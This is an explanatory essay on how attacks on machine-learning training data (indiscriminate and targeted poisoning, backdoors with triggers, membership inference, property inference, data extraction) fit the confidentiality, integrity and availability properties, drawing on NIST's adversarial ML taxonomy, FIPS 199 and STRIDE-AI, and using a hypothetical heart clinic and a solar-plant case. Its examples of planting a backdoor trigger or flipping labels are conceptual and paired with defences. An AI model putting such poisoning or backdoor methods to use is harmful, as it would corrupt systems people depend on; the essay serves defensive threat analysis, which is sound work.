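# Which attacks on machine learning training data breach confidentiality, integrity or availability

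## Training data, the three security properties and threat models

Training data consists of the records, labels and documents from which a machine learning model learns, including the data that developers use for fine-tuning (further training of an existing model for a narrower job). A model's behaviour comes from this data rather than from rules that a programmer writes, so someone who alters the data can alter the model. Someone who can only query the finished model may still learn about the people in the data.

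Information security describes harm to information by three properties. Confidentiality concerns who may see the information, integrity whether it is intact and genuine, and availability whether the people who need it can access and use it. Security staff sort attacks by property because each property needs different protections. For example, a backup can't undo a leak, and encrypting a record doesn't correct a label that was already wrong. The sorting is usually easy for an ordinary file but harder for training data, because the harm may appear in the file, the model or both.

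### From patient record to trained model

A hypothetical heart clinic has 1,000 patient records and wants a model that sorts new referrals into "urgent" and "routine". The records come from its own files, a partner hospital and forms that patients fill in at home. A cardiologist reads each record and chooses a label, which a contractor types in. The clinic stores the labelled file on a server, with a backup elsewhere and, very likely, a copy on an analyst's laptop. To train the model, an algorithm goes through the records many times and adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, to reduce a loss function, which measures how far the predictions are from the labels. Once the model does well enough on records outside the training file, doctors start to use it.

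An attacker can exploit each of these steps, sometimes without breaking into any system. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the attack taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes an incident at VirusTotal, a service that collects and classifies suspicious files. Attackers submitted similar but not identical samples of one ransomware family through a virus-sharing platform to get the family misclassified. Other attackers sent millions of emails to Gmail to try to corrupt its spam filter. Both systems kept learning from new submissions after their release, so attackers could still target their training data after the first training run.

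Deleting the file after training would not make the clinic safe either, because traces of the records remain in the model's parameters. A model tends to have a lower loss on records from its training data than on unfamiliar ones, and that gap alone helps an outsider guess which records it was trained on. Neural networks can also memorise individual records. Vassilev and colleagues cite work by Feldman showing that memorising training labels can be necessary for close to the best possible accuracy on new cases, so it is hard to dismiss memorisation as a programming fault. Cryptographic methods can protect the records throughout training, but the finished model may still leak information about them when someone queries it. An attacker can therefore reach the clinic's data either through the places where people collect, label and keep it or through the model.

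### The three properties in FIPS 199

NIST's *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (2004), usually known as FIPS 199, gives the standard American definitions of confidentiality, integrity and availability. It applies to US federal agencies, with exceptions for classified information and national security systems, and private operators of critical infrastructure may adopt it. NIST took the definitions from the Federal Information Security Management Act of 2002 and added a sentence to each on what counts as a loss. The definitions are broader than the everyday meanings of the three words, which matters for training data.

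Confidentiality means "preserving authorized restrictions on information access and disclosure", and the definition explicitly covers personal privacy and proprietary information. Confidentiality is lost when information is disclosed without authorisation, as when a thief copies the clinic's file. Because the definition covers privacy, confidentiality may also be lost when an outsider who never touches the file works out from the model that a certain woman is a patient there, though not everyone accepts that reading.

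Integrity means "guarding against improper information modification or destruction". Because this includes destruction, someone who deletes 200 of the 1,000 records breaches integrity even if the other 800 are accurate. The definition also includes authenticity (the information really comes from its stated source) and non-repudiation (whoever made an entry cannot credibly deny it later). The definition covers "improper" modification, but the sentence on losses mentions only "unauthorized" modification or destruction. If a patient lies on the clinic's form, the false entry is surely improper, but it is less clearly unauthorised because the patient has permission to fill in the form. Much the same applies to attackers who submit bad data through a channel open to the public.

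Availability means "ensuring timely and reliable access to and use of information". Information can be accessible but unusable. After ransomware encrypts the clinic's file, for example, staff can still find and copy it, but they cannot train a model on it. The sentence on losses also covers disruption of access to or use of "an information system", and a model in daily service is at least part of such a system. An analyst can therefore assess the availability of the file or of the model, and the results may differ.

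The definitions also overlap, because deletion both destroys information and cuts off access to it. The NIST practice guide *Identifying and Protecting Assets Against Ransomware and Other Destructive Events* (Cawthra, Ekstrom and colleagues, 2020) treats ransomware as a matter of data integrity, although victims first notice that they cannot get at their data. Short summaries of FIPS 199 obscure this overlap. Radack's NIST bulletin on the standard, *Federal Information Processing Standard (FIPS) 199* (2004), gives the full definitions but also a quick version, in which a loss of integrity is just unauthorised modification and a loss of availability is just denial of service. An analyst who used the quick version would not count the 200 deleted records as a loss of integrity.

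FIPS 199 also grades the damage that a loss could do. The impact is low if the adverse effect is limited, moderate if it is serious, and high if it is severe or catastrophic, for instance if people could die. The organisation then writes down one grade for each property. For the clinic's file the result might be:

SC (training records) = {(confidentiality, moderate), (integrity, high), (availability, low)}

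"SC" stands for security category. Disclosure could seriously harm patients without endangering their lives. Wrong labels could send someone with a failing heart to the back of the queue. Losing access to the file for a week would only delay the next training run. If doctors consult the model every hour, though, the model's availability may deserve a "high", so the clinic has to decide first whether it is grading the file or the model.

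### The parts of a threat model

A threat model describes the asset that needs protection and the goal, knowledge and capability of the attackers who threaten it.

The asset may be the file, the labels, the trained model or one fact about a patient. The goal is what the attacker wants to happen to the asset. Researchers also classify attacks by the attacker's knowledge. A white-box attacker knows the whole system, including the training data and model design, a black-box attacker knows little or nothing about how it works, and a grey-box attacker is somewhere in between. Vassilev and colleagues call the white-box assumption very strong, and researchers make it mainly to test a system against the worst case.

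Capability is what the attacker can do. In the same taxonomy, it covers control over training records, their labels, the model's parameters, the training algorithm's source code and the inputs to the finished model. The weakest capability is query access, which lets the attacker send inputs and read the answers. Knowledge and capability can also increase each other. For example, a person who can read the clinic's file but not change it may use its contents to design a stronger attack by another route.

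Two people might threaten the clinic. The contractor who types in the labels wants to wreck the model, can change any label and knows nothing about the algorithm. An insurance company employee wants to find out whether an applicant has a heart condition, already knows the applicant's age and blood pressure, and can only send queries. Tighter permissions on the file would hinder the contractor but not the insurer's employee. Checklists such as Microsoft's STRIDE, a list of six threat types, help an analyst think of attackers they would otherwise miss, but someone still has to fill in the four parts for each attacker.

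### Properties, requirements and controls

Integrity is a property, a condition that protection should preserve, but people often use the word to mean a rule about integrity or the software that enforces the rule. In NIST's catalogue of security and privacy controls, a requirement is an obligation that law or policy places on an organisation or, more broadly, an expression of what its stakeholders need to protect. A control is a safeguard that the organisation selects to satisfy its requirements. A property is more general than either and cannot be tested in the abstract. Requirements are most useful when they state, in testable terms, how far a property must hold for a given asset.

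The relevant property for the clinic is integrity. One requirement could be that, before each training run, the clinic detects any label that has changed since the cardiologist approved the file. The controls could be a digital signature on the approved file and a short list of people who may write to it. An auditor can test the requirement by altering a label and checking whether the clinic detects the change before the next training run. The signature won't reveal labels that the contractor mistyped before the approval. Those errors need a separate requirement, for example that a second cardiologist relabels 50 randomly chosen records and disagrees with no more than two of the original labels.

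Confidentiality also needs separate requirements for the file and the model. Access limits can enforce a requirement such as "Only clinic staff can open the file". A requirement for the model could be that an outsider with query access, given a record that is equally likely to be in the file or not, guesses correctly at most 55 per cent of the time. The matching control is differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one record can change the output of training. Vassilev and colleagues note that its definition limits how often such guesses can succeed, and that the protection tends to make the model somewhat less accurate. A clinic that wrote down only "confidentiality: moderate" could restrict access to the file without considering the model.

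### The families of attack

In the simplest attacks, an intruder copies, alters or deletes the 1,000 records as they could any other file, or encrypts them and demands a ransom.

Data poisoning means adding or altering training records in order to change the model that results. Its forms differ in how much of the model's behaviour they affect:

- Indiscriminate poisoning raises a model's errors across most inputs. The contractor flips the labels on 300 of the 1,000 records, and the model becomes unreliable for nearly everyone. Flipping labels may take a large share of the data, and the damage usually shows up in ordinary accuracy tests.
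- Targeted poisoning changes the output for a few chosen inputs and leaves the rest intact. The contractor adds five records that closely resemble one particular man, all with the label "routine", and the model then ranks him as routine while it sorts other patients as before.
- A backdoor is learned behaviour that appears only when an input contains the attacker's trigger. The contractor puts a rare referral code into 20 records and labels them "routine"; from then on an urgent case that carries the code comes out as routine. The attacker has to influence both the training data and the later input.

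An attacker who cannot choose the labels can still try clean-label poisoning, which relies only on the content of the records. The patients who fill in forms at home cannot choose the labels, because the cardiologist decides them.

Other attacks leave the data unchanged and draw information out of the model. Membership inference uses a model's behaviour to infer whether a given record was in its training data. Everyone in the clinic's file is a heart patient, so learning that a person's record was in it reveals their diagnosis. Training data extraction recovers the content of training records from a trained model. If the clinic also fine-tuned a language model on its doctors' notes, a well-chosen prompt might make it reproduce a sentence from one of them.

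In property inference, the attacker learns a fact about the training set as a whole, for example that 40 per cent of the 1,000 patients come from one poor district. The clinic may regard that figure as secret even if it identifies no single patient. Differential privacy helps little because it limits the influence of single records. Vassilev and colleagues report that several attempts to use it against property inference gave negative results.

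### One attack under two labels

Published mappings assign families of attack to security properties, but they disagree about poisoning, a well-known family. Vassilev and colleagues class indiscriminate poisoning as an attack on availability, because it degrades the whole model and can in effect prevent its use. They class targeted poisoning and backdoors as violations of integrity. OWASP's *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning*, an entry in a widely used list of security risks for applications built on language models, classes all data poisoning as an integrity attack because it is tampering.

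FIPS 199 gives some support for classifying the contractor's change to the clinic's file as a loss of either integrity or availability. Flipping three hundred labels is an unauthorised modification of information, which is a loss of integrity. Leaving doctors with a triage model they can't rely on looks like a disruption in the use of an information system, which is a loss of availability.

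## Mapping attacks by their effect on the trained model

The heart clinic's contractor could ruin the model for nearly everyone or change its answer for one man. In the file, both attacks would appear only as unauthorised changes. Researchers who study attacks on machine learning therefore tend to classify them by their effect on the trained model, meaning what the attacker makes the model do or reveal.

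### Errors that let attackers in and errors that stop the system working

Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006), in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, set out an early version of this approach. Their running example is an intrusion detection system, a program that learns to sort network traffic into normal activity and intrusions. They describe each attack on such a program along three axes:

- Influence: a causative attack changes what the system learns, through its training data. An exploratory attack leaves the training alone and probes or analyses the system to find out what it will let through.
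- Specificity: a targeted attack concerns one input or a small set of inputs. In an indiscriminate attack, any error in a broad class will do. Most attacks fall somewhere between these extremes.
- Security violation: the attack breaches either integrity or availability.

An integrity attack makes an intrusion detection system classify intrusions as normal (false negatives), so harmful traffic gets through. An availability attack causes so many errors, including false alarms about harmless traffic, that the system becomes effectively unusable. For example, an attacker might make it reject so many legitimate web connections that the administrator switches it off.

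*The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) develops the same group's scheme and ties each property to a goal: integrity means keeping attackers from reaching the system's assets, and availability means keeping them from disrupting its normal operation. The paper illustrates both with a spam filter that retrains on incoming mail. A spammer planning a campaign first sends harmless messages that contain the campaign's words in a different order. A filter that only counts words can't tell these messages from the campaign's, so it learns to let the campaign through, which breaches integrity. Another attacker sends spam padded with ordinary words. The filter starts to treat those words as signs of spam and blocks normal mail, which breaches availability.

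Defenders can use the integrity or availability label to decide which errors to count. An integrity attack does damage mainly through false negatives and an availability attack mainly through false positives, so either could go unnoticed in an overall error rate. In their 2006 paper, Barreno and colleagues suggested testing a newly trained system on known intrusions and variants of them. If the system misses a disproportionate number, someone may have tampered with the training.

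The scheme fits the clinic less well. In 2010, Barreno and colleagues limited their analysis to systems that separate harmful inputs from benign ones. The clinic's model also has two classes, but urgent patients are not harmful inputs. If the model ranks an urgent patient as routine, most people would say its integrity had suffered, even though no harmful input got through.

Even for security systems, the label depends on which system the analyst is considering. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Huang, Joseph and colleagues (2011) describe an attack on a detector that learns the usual pattern of traffic in a large network and looks for unusual surges, such as denial-of-service attacks, which flood a target with traffic. The attacker adds extra traffic along the route they intend to flood, so the detector learns to accept large swings there. When the researchers increased the extra traffic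 by 5 or 15 per cent a week, the detector missed significantly more floods within a few weeks. Increases of 1 or 2 per cent took many weeks to have the same effect but were stealthier. Huang and colleagues class the poisoning as an integrity attack because the detector lets hostile traffic through, although the flood that follows is an attack on the network's availability.

They also added privacy violations, in which an attacker obtains information from the learning system that compromises its users' secrecy or privacy. The 2006 scheme had no category for such attacks, so the insurance employee's queries to the clinic's model would not have fit into it.

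### Definitions for models other than filters

*SoK* ("systematization of knowledge"), a survey by Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), gives definitions that can be applied to the clinic. An attack on integrity makes the model produce outputs or behaviour the attacker has chosen. An attack on availability tries to prevent access to meaningful outputs or to the system's features, for instance by making the model unreliable or slow. An attack on confidentiality tries to expose the model or its training data. *SoK* adds privacy as a fourth property, for cases where the exposed data concerns people, such as patients.

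Papernot and colleagues then pair confidentiality with privacy, because in both cases the attacker extracts information about the model or its data. They pair integrity with availability because both concern the model's outputs, and attackers often use similar methods against them. They also consider availability "ill defined" for a model on its own, though it makes sense for the whole system around the model. Suppose an attacker shows a self-driving car an image that makes it stop at once. The model has produced an output that the attacker chose, and if the car blocks a motorway, the attacker has also denied other drivers the use of the road.

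For poisoning, breaches of integrity and availability may differ only in degree. Papernot and colleagues cite experiments by Biggio and others on support vector machines, an older type of classifier. Flipping about 40 per cent of the labels at random degraded the classifier's predictions. An attacker who started with the records that the model classified with confidence needed to flip only about 30 per cent for a comparable drop. In the clinic's file, that would be about 400 and 300 labels, though its model might degrade more or less easily than the ones in the experiments.

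Papernot and colleagues also give a theoretical limit from Kearns and others. If an attacker can alter a share β of the training data, no learning algorithm can be sure of keeping its error rate down to ε unless

β ≤ ε / (1 + ε)

For an error rate of 10 per cent, the right-hand side is 0.1 / 1.1, or about 0.09. An attacker who controls more than about 90 of the clinic's 1,000 records could therefore prevent the clinic from reaching 90 per cent accuracy with any algorithm. The formula does not specify the error rate at which a faulty model counts as unavailable. Papernot and colleagues discuss these attacks under integrity, but add that an attacker with no limits could make the system completely unavailable.

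*Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019) contains a table of attacks for engineers, lawyers and policymakers, which Microsoft used in its own development process. The table labels membership inference and model inversion (recovering private features of the training data through queries) as breaches of confidentiality. It labels poisoning as a breach of integrity alone, even when the poisoning is indiscriminate, which the paper describes as aiming for an effect like denial of service. In one of the paper's examples, researchers made 8 per cent of the training data malicious for a model that predicts doses of the blood thinner warfarin, and the dose changed by about 75 per cent for half of the patients.

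The definitions Siva Kumar and colleagues use help to explain the choice. They define availability as authorised people being able to access the system, and doctors can still open a poisoned model and get a dose from it. They define integrity as only authorised people being able to modify the system. That is harder to reconcile with another column of the same table, where they judge that poisoning involves no violation of access rights because an attacker can send bad data through the same channel as any other user. Taken literally, their definition of integrity doesn't explain why a permitted submission breaches it. The obvious explanation is that the attacker has made the model do something its owners didn't want, but that is a judgement about the effect and has little to do with permission.

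### How an objective and a capability identify an attack

Vassilev and colleagues avoid some of these difficulties by describing the attacker's objective separately from the attacker's means. For predictive AI, which assigns a class or a number to an input as the clinic's triage model does, they give three objectives:

- In an availability breakdown, the attacker disrupts other people's timely and reliable access to the system's services. The attack may take place during training, but users typically feel its effects after the system's release.
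- In an integrity violation, the attacker makes the system perform badly at its intended task and produce predictions that serve the attacker's own objective.
- In a privacy compromise, the attacker obtains restricted or proprietary information about the training data or the model. Vassilev and colleagues use "privacy" where conventional security taxonomies would say "confidentiality".

They combine these objectives with six capabilities. Four are control over training data, model parameters, model inputs and source code. The other two are query access and a "label limit", which is really a restriction because the attacker can supply training records but can't choose their labels.

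Identifying an attack usually requires knowing both the attacker's objective and their capabilities. The clinic's contractor controls both records and labels. If the contractor wants to make the model useless, the attack is availability poisoning. If the contractor wants the model to misrank one man, it is targeted poisoning, which violates integrity. A contractor who can also get a rare referral code onto a later patient's form controls the model's inputs too, and so can use a backdoor. Vassilev and colleagues note that backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that need control of both training and test data, though an attacker who controls the source code can also insert one.

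The patients who fill in forms at home work under a label limit, meaning they don't control the labels on their data. A patient who tries to make the model misbehave is therefore carrying out clean-label poisoning, whether the goal is to ruin the model or change one prediction. The insurance employee has only query access and could use it to breach privacy through attacks such as membership inference and property inference. An attacker with the same access who wanted to reduce availability could try an energy-latency attack, which uses demanding inputs to slow the model down or increase its energy use.

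The NIST taxonomy ties an attack's specificity more closely to the property it violates than the 2006 scheme does. For Barreno and colleagues, an attack on availability could be targeted, such as one that makes a system unusable for one person or service. Vassilev and colleagues describe availability poisoning as typically indiscriminate and treat targeted poisoning as a matter of integrity. The contractor could, for example, poison the clinic's model so that it fails only for patients from the partner hospital. In the 2006 scheme, this could be a targeted attack on availability, because doctors there could no longer use the model. In the NIST taxonomy, it resembles subpopulation poisoning, which affects a whole group of similar inputs and is a form of targeted poisoning, and therefore an attack on integrity.

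### The training data entries in NIST's index

The March 2025 edition of the taxonomy opens with an index that gives each class of attack an identifier and lists it under one or more violations. One part of the index covers predictive AI, and the other covers generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. The table below shows the entries that concern training data.

| Attack class | Identifier | Predictive AI | Generative AI |
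|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | NISTAML.013 | Availability | Availability, integrity |
| Clean-label poisoning | NISTAML.012 | Availability, integrity | No entry |
| Targeted poisoning | NISTAML.024 | Integrity | Integrity |
| Backdoor poisoning | NISTAML.023 | Integrity | Integrity, privacy |
| Clean-label backdoor | NISTAML.021 | Integrity | No entry |
| Reconstruction | NISTAML.032 | Privacy | No entry |
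| Membership inference | NISTAML.033 | Privacy | Privacy |
| Property inference | NISTAML.034 | Privacy | No entry |
| Training data attacks | NISTAML.037 | No entry | Privacy |
| Data extraction | NISTAML.038 | No entry | Privacy |

The table omits model poisoning because the attacker changes the model's parameters directly. The index also has headings for supply chain attacks and for misuse of generative AI. The supply chain headings describe the attacker's route rather than the effect.

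For predictive AI, the index lists clean-label poisoning under both availability and integrity, which makes sense because the name describes a restriction on the attacker, who may have either objective. It lists data poisoning under both only for generative AI. For predictive AI, data poisoning appears under availability alone, although Vassilev and colleagues also use the term for targeted and backdoor attacks elsewhere in the taxonomy. An analyst who looks up "data poisoning" in the predictive half could wrongly conclude that poisoning never threatens integrity. OWASP puts all data poisoning under integrity, and part of the disagreement therefore comes from the two organisations using the term for different sets of attacks.

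Papers sometimes classify even the same attack differently. Perdisci and others added misleading traffic to the training data of Polygraph, which generates signatures for recognising computer worms, to stop it learning useful ones. Papernot and colleagues discuss this attack under integrity, while Vassilev and colleagues call it one of the first availability attacks. Both labels are defensible, since a detector without useful signatures lets worms through and is also of little use.

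Another of NIST's availability examples looks even more like an integrity attack. The attacker targets a detector that protects an industrial control system and retrains on data from the running plant. The attacker imitates the signals of corrupted sensors during training so that the detector later misses real attacks. Huang and colleagues classify their very similar attack on the network traffic detector as an integrity attack. Labelling by effect is consistent only if analysts first agree whether a detector that misses attacks has given a wrong answer (integrity) or stopped doing its job (availability).

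NIST announced plans to update the taxonomy every year (NIST, 2025) but has not issued a newer edition since March 2025. In April 2025 it replaced the file with one that corrected the authors' affiliations and the descriptions of figures. In June 2025 it added a notice to the web page for the report (Vassilev and colleagues) about an error on page x, with a link to the changes planned for a future edition. Page x contains the entire predictive half of the index and the first generative entries, so anyone who copies labels from it should check the planned changes first.

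The headings have also changed between editions. Vassilev told SC Media (*NIST releases new AI attack taxonomy with expanded GenAI section*) that the team had renamed the "abuse" class "misuse" to cover a wider range of exploits. SC Media includes data poisoning among the attacks now in that class, presumably when the attacker wants to get around a model's restrictions. But the index lists only prompt injection under misuse, in which an attacker puts instructions into a model's input.

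### Choosing a defence by its effect

The best argument for labelling attacks by effect is that different effects call for different defences, even when the attackers make the same kind of change to the file. Accuracy tests usually reveal availability poisoning, but Vassilev and colleagues note that developers may prefer to prevent it before the model exists, so many defences work on the training data. One early method adds records to the training set one at a time and excludes any that lower the model's accuracy. It might well catch many of the contractor's 300 flipped labels.

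The same method would probably miss five records about one man, because they hardly affect accuracy. Vassilev and colleagues call targeted poisoning "notoriously challenging" to defend against and cite a proof that defences against subpopulation poisoning face basic limits. They suggest reducing the risk with access controls, checks on the data and records of where it came from, and mention differential privacy as a possible defence.

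To detect backdoors, some defenders try to reconstruct the trigger by searching for a pattern that reliably makes the model misclassify its inputs. At the clinic, this search might find the rare referral code. These methods generally assume a fixed trigger, so newer backdoors whose trigger varies with the input are harder to find. The search would not help against the attack on one man, because that attack has no trigger.

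These differences support classifying attacks by effect, but they give less support for classifying them by the three broad properties. The NIST taxonomy places both targeted poisoning and backdoors under integrity, yet searching for triggers helps only against backdoors. A clinic that recorded "integrity violation" without the attack class would not know which test to run.

### What the labels tell a data custodian

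A data custodian is responsible for storing the data and controlling access to it. At the clinic, she manages the server, the backup and the list of people who may change the file. She could reasonably object that she can't tell what to protect from labels based on the model's behaviour. From "targeted poisoning violates integrity", she learns that the model may misrank a patient, but the attacker could have used the home forms, the contractor's account or the partner hospital's records.

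The index omits some threats to her file. Vassilev and colleagues concentrate on attacks that exploit how machine learning systems learn from data, and leave attacks on the platforms that run them to conventional cybersecurity taxonomies. Their privacy category covers leaks from a model in use. Papernot and colleagues also exclude unauthorised access to the machine that holds the training data, which they consider an ordinary access control problem. These limits are sensible for a research survey, but a custodian who used the index as her checklist for confidentiality would find membership inference and miss the theft of all 1,000 records. She would also miss ransomware on the server.

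The scheme also leaves out accidents. If the contractor mistypes 300 labels, the model may be as bad as if the contractor had changed them deliberately, but there is no attacker and no objective. Vassilev and colleagues exclude such faults from their taxonomy. The custodian still has to deal with them, and the same comparison with the cardiologist's original labels would reveal both accidental and deliberate changes.

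A defender of the approach can reply that the clinic's loss depends on what the attacker wants to achieve. Suppose the contractor changes 20 labels from "urgent" to "routine". If the records have nothing unusual in common, the model may hardly change. If they all contain the rare referral code, the contractor may have created a backdoor that sends an urgent patient with that code to the back of the queue. Both cases involve the same number of edits and the same permission, and the server's log might look the same too. A custodian who records only that 20 labels were changed without authorisation can't say whether the impact under FIPS 199 is low or high, because that depends on what the model will do.

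The capabilities in the NIST taxonomy also address part of the custodian's objection. She can check the contractor's account for threats that require control over labels, and the home forms for threats that work under a label limit. She still has to work out which files, accounts and suppliers "training data control" refers to in her case, and add theft, deletion and accidents from another source.

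The reply works better for assessing risks in advance than for handling an incident, because an attacker's objective is rarely visible in the data. An attacker may also fail to achieve that objective, for example by trying to change one man's result and instead spoiling the model for everyone. If the custodian discovers the 20 changed labels before the next training run, someone has already tampered with the file, but there is no new model to examine.

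## Mapping attacks by the harm to the data set

The other main way to map attacks is by the harm they do to the data. An analyst treats the training file as an asset and asks which of its security properties an attack removes. By this standard, the contractor's 20 unauthorised label changes are a loss of integrity, and the custodian can record it on the same day.

Mapping attacks by the harm to the data set suits people who protect data without knowing how others will use it. The clinic might use the 1,000 records to train its triage model this year and a readmission model next year, and it might also share the file with a university. The partner hospital supplies some of the records but may never see any of the models. The damage to the file from the 20 changed labels is the same for every use, but an analyst who classified them by their effect would need a separate answer for each model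 and could not yet give one for some models.

An analyst who starts from the data also covers the theft, ransomware and accidents that NIST's taxonomy leaves out. Each asset has a location and an owner, so the analyst knows whom to ask for a fix.

*Modeling Threats to AI-ML Systems Using STRIDE* (Mauri and Damiani, 2022) is written for security staff who have to deal with machine learning, rather than AI specialists who deal with security. Mauri and Damiani think the many published attacks have left these staff unsure how to respond. In their view, a fixed catalogue of past attacks helps less than a list of assets, which an analyst can use to check which properties a given failure breaches. They also point out that much of the risk may lie outside the organisation, since developers routinely get data from third parties. The clinic can't control the partner hospital's servers, but if it lists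 the hospital's records as an asset, it will at least have to consider them.

### STRIDE and its six properties

Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg created STRIDE at Microsoft as a checklist for software in general. Each of its six letters stands for a type of threat that breaches one property: confidentiality, integrity, availability, authenticity, non-repudiation or authorisation (people can do only what they have permission to do). STRIDE treats authenticity and non-repudiation as separate from integrity, which includes both in FIPS 199.

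| Threat | Property it breaches | Example at the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authenticity | An outsider submits records in the partner hospital's name |
| Tampering | Integrity | The contractor flips labels |
| Repudiation | Non-repudiation | The contractor deletes the log of label changes and denies making them |
| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | A thief copies the file |
| Denial of service | Availability | An attacker overloads the server, so the training run can't read the file |
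| Elevation of privilege | Authorisation | An analyst who may only read the file gains permission to change it |

One attack can involve several of these threats. An outsider might log in as the contractor (spoofing) and then flip labels (tampering). Recording both is useful because spoofing calls for a stronger login and tampering calls for a comparison with the cardiologist's original labels.

*A Threat Analysis Methodology for Security Requirements Elicitation* (Wilhjelm and Younis, 2020) had already applied STRIDE to an example machine learning system. It combined STRIDE with data-flow diagrams, which show how data moves through a system, to find threats early enough to influence the system's requirements. Microsoft has also published guidance on AI threats that builds on STRIDE. Mauri and Damiani criticize that guidance for not defining the security properties for machine learning, and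 they set out to define them.

### From an asset to a threat in STRIDE-AI

In *STRIDE-AI* (2021), Mauri and Damiani presented their method mainly for data. The 2022 paper extends it to models and to artefacts such as the hardware design.

The analyst begins by listing the assets under six headings: data, models, actors, processes, tools and artefacts. The custodian's single file is usually several assets, because different people handle the data at different stages. At the clinic, the patients' forms and the hospital's records are raw data. They become labelled data once the contractor types in the cardiologist's labels. The developers may also set aside some validation data, which they use to decide when to stop training but not to train the algorithm. If the file has too few patients with a rare condition, they may create augmented data by generating artificial variations on those patients'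 records.

The next step is to ask how each asset could fail. Mauri and Damiani use failure mode and effects analysis, which engineers first used in the military and then in aerospace. The asset's owner writes down what the asset should and must not do. Other staff then work out which functions depend on other assets and list the defects that could impair each function, with their causes and effects. The 2022 paper supplies plain questions to help them, such as how people could misuse the asset and what has gone wrong with it before.

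Labelled data fails when enough records are missing, enough are false or enough labels are wrong. Raw data can fail without any attacker. If nearly all the clinic's patients are men over 60, the file may be a poor basis for a model that will also rank young women, even if every entry is accurate, and adding more records of the same kind would not help.

The analyst then matches each failure to the property it breaches, and the property to a STRIDE threat. For example, records from a false source breach authenticity, so the threat is spoofing, while flipped labels breach integrity, so the threat is tampering. The analyst looks for known attacks only after this step, and asks the developers whether the conditions for those attacks exist in their system.

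Because known attacks come last, an analyst can record a threat that nobody has yet carried out. For example, Mauri and Damiani count the written requirements for a model as an asset and list denial of service as a threat to them, although they knew of no direct attack on requirements. However, the result depends on how many failures people can think of. Mauri and Damiani accept that nobody will think of them all at first, and they expect analysts to keep updating the list as research on attacks advances.

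### Properties of raw, labelled, validation and augmented data

The 2022 paper gives each type of data its own set of properties and threats. The table below shows the four types that matter most for training.

| Data | Properties | Threats | Attacks that Mauri and Damiani cite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | Authenticity, confidentiality, availability, authorisation | Spoofing, information disclosure, denial of service, elevation of privilege | A company publishes biased data in the hope that competitors will train on it; an attacker stealthily modifies raw data |
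| Labelled | Authenticity, integrity | Spoofing, tampering | An attacker adds so many random records that no model can learn from the data; an attacker plants a backdoor |
| Validation | Integrity, availability | Tampering, denial of service | An attacker corrupts a small part of the data so that training ends too soon |
| Augmented | Integrity, availability | Tampering, denial of service | An attacker hides harmful records among the artificial ones |

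The entry for validation data shows the benefit of dividing up the file. Developers often stop training when the error on the validation data starts to rise, because that suggests the model is fitting the training records too closely. According to Mauri and Damiani, changing a single validation record may be enough to cause a false rise and end training early. A clinic that carefully checked 900 training records but left 100 validation records in an open folder would be exposed to this attack. NIST's index of attacks has no separate entry for it.

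The 2022 paper also adds an entry for pre-processed data, which developers have cleaned and converted for training. It mentions image-scaling attacks, in which a picture looks different after software resizes it to a particular size. If the clinic trained on scans, a cardiologist could approve an image at full size and the algorithm could learn from a different one. A check on the stored file would find nothing wrong because the file would not have changed.

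Other entries are harder to defend. Mauri and Damiani don't assign integrity to raw data, even though one of the attacks they cite modifies it. They don't assign confidentiality to labelled data, although the clinic's labelled file contains everything in the raw records plus a doctor's judgement of each patient. They formally define a training set's confidentiality by how much a model's behaviour reveals about any one record, and they extend the definition to validation and augmented data, yet they don't assign confidentiality to any of the three. They list membership inference only as an attack on the deployed model.

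An analyst should therefore treat these entries as suggestions and check them against the system being analyzed. Mauri and Damiani did much the same when they applied the method themselves.

### The solar power case

Their example system predicts equipment failures at the solar plants of Light-source, a large European renewable energy company. Sensors at each plant send readings such as voltage and power output to a data logger, a networked card that signs them. The company's platform receives the readings and labels the ones intended for training. It then streams them to TOREADOR, a platform from an EU research project, where an algorithm trains the model. The predictions go back to the company, whose staff use them to decide which parts to maintain before they break.

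The training data stream consists of labelled data, so Mauri and Damiani conclude that it needs integrity and authenticity, and that the threats are tampering and spoofing. A spoofing attacker poses as the TOREADOR model to the company's platform, or as the platform to the model, and might use a stolen password to do so. Mauri and Damiani note that TOREADOR supports two-factor authentication, but this helps little if the company's staff log in with only a username and password.

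For each threat, Mauri and Damiani draw a threat tree, a diagram of the different ways to carry it out. The tree for tampering has two main branches. An attacker could inject false records that didn't come from the company, or flip the labels on genuine ones. Mauri and Damiani delete the branch for injected records because a false record would lack a valid signature from the data loggers. They keep the branch for flipped labels because the company adds the labels after the loggers have signed the readings, so a reading with a flipped label still has a valid signature.

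In a taxonomy based on the model's behaviour, injected records and flipped labels might both count as targeted poisoning, because an attacker could use either to make the model miss the failure of one machine. Following the data from the sensor to the algorithm shows that the existing control stops injected records but not flipped labels. It also shows where the company could add another control. If it signed each record again after adding the label, it could detect labels flipped on the way to TOREADOR, but not labels flipped before the second signature by an employee with access to them.

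The heart clinic has the same gap. The partner hospital could sign its records before sending them, which would expose an outsider's forgeries. But the contractor types in the labels later, so the hospital's signature would not cover them.

The 2021 paper applies the method to nine data and model assets in the solar power system. Mauri and Damiani assign integrity to all the raw data, contrary to their general table, and confidentiality to none of the assets. Leaving out confidentiality may be reasonable for voltage readings, especially as the training data contains only dummy metadata in place of details such as a plant's location, but it would be a serious omission for a clinic's data. They assign availability only to the model's predictions, so an analyst who followed this mapping would not record the loss of stored readings to ransomware as a loss of availability.

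Mauri and Damiani rank the threats with DREAD, a scoring scheme designed to go with STRIDE. An analyst scores each threat from 1 to 10 for damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability, then averages the five scores.

| Threat | Damage | Reproducibility | Exploitability | Affected users | Discoverability | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing (training data) | 5 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 7 | 4.0 |
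| Tampering (training data) | 7 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 5 | 4.4 |
| Tampering (trained model) | 6 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 5.2 |

All three are rated as medium risks. The order of the two threats to the data is sensitive to the scoring, because a damage score of 7 instead of 5 for spoofing would have made their ratings equal. Mauri and Damiani acknowledge that the ratings are subjective and can be inconsistent. They use DREAD only for a quick first assessment, and security experts no longer recommend relying on it alone.

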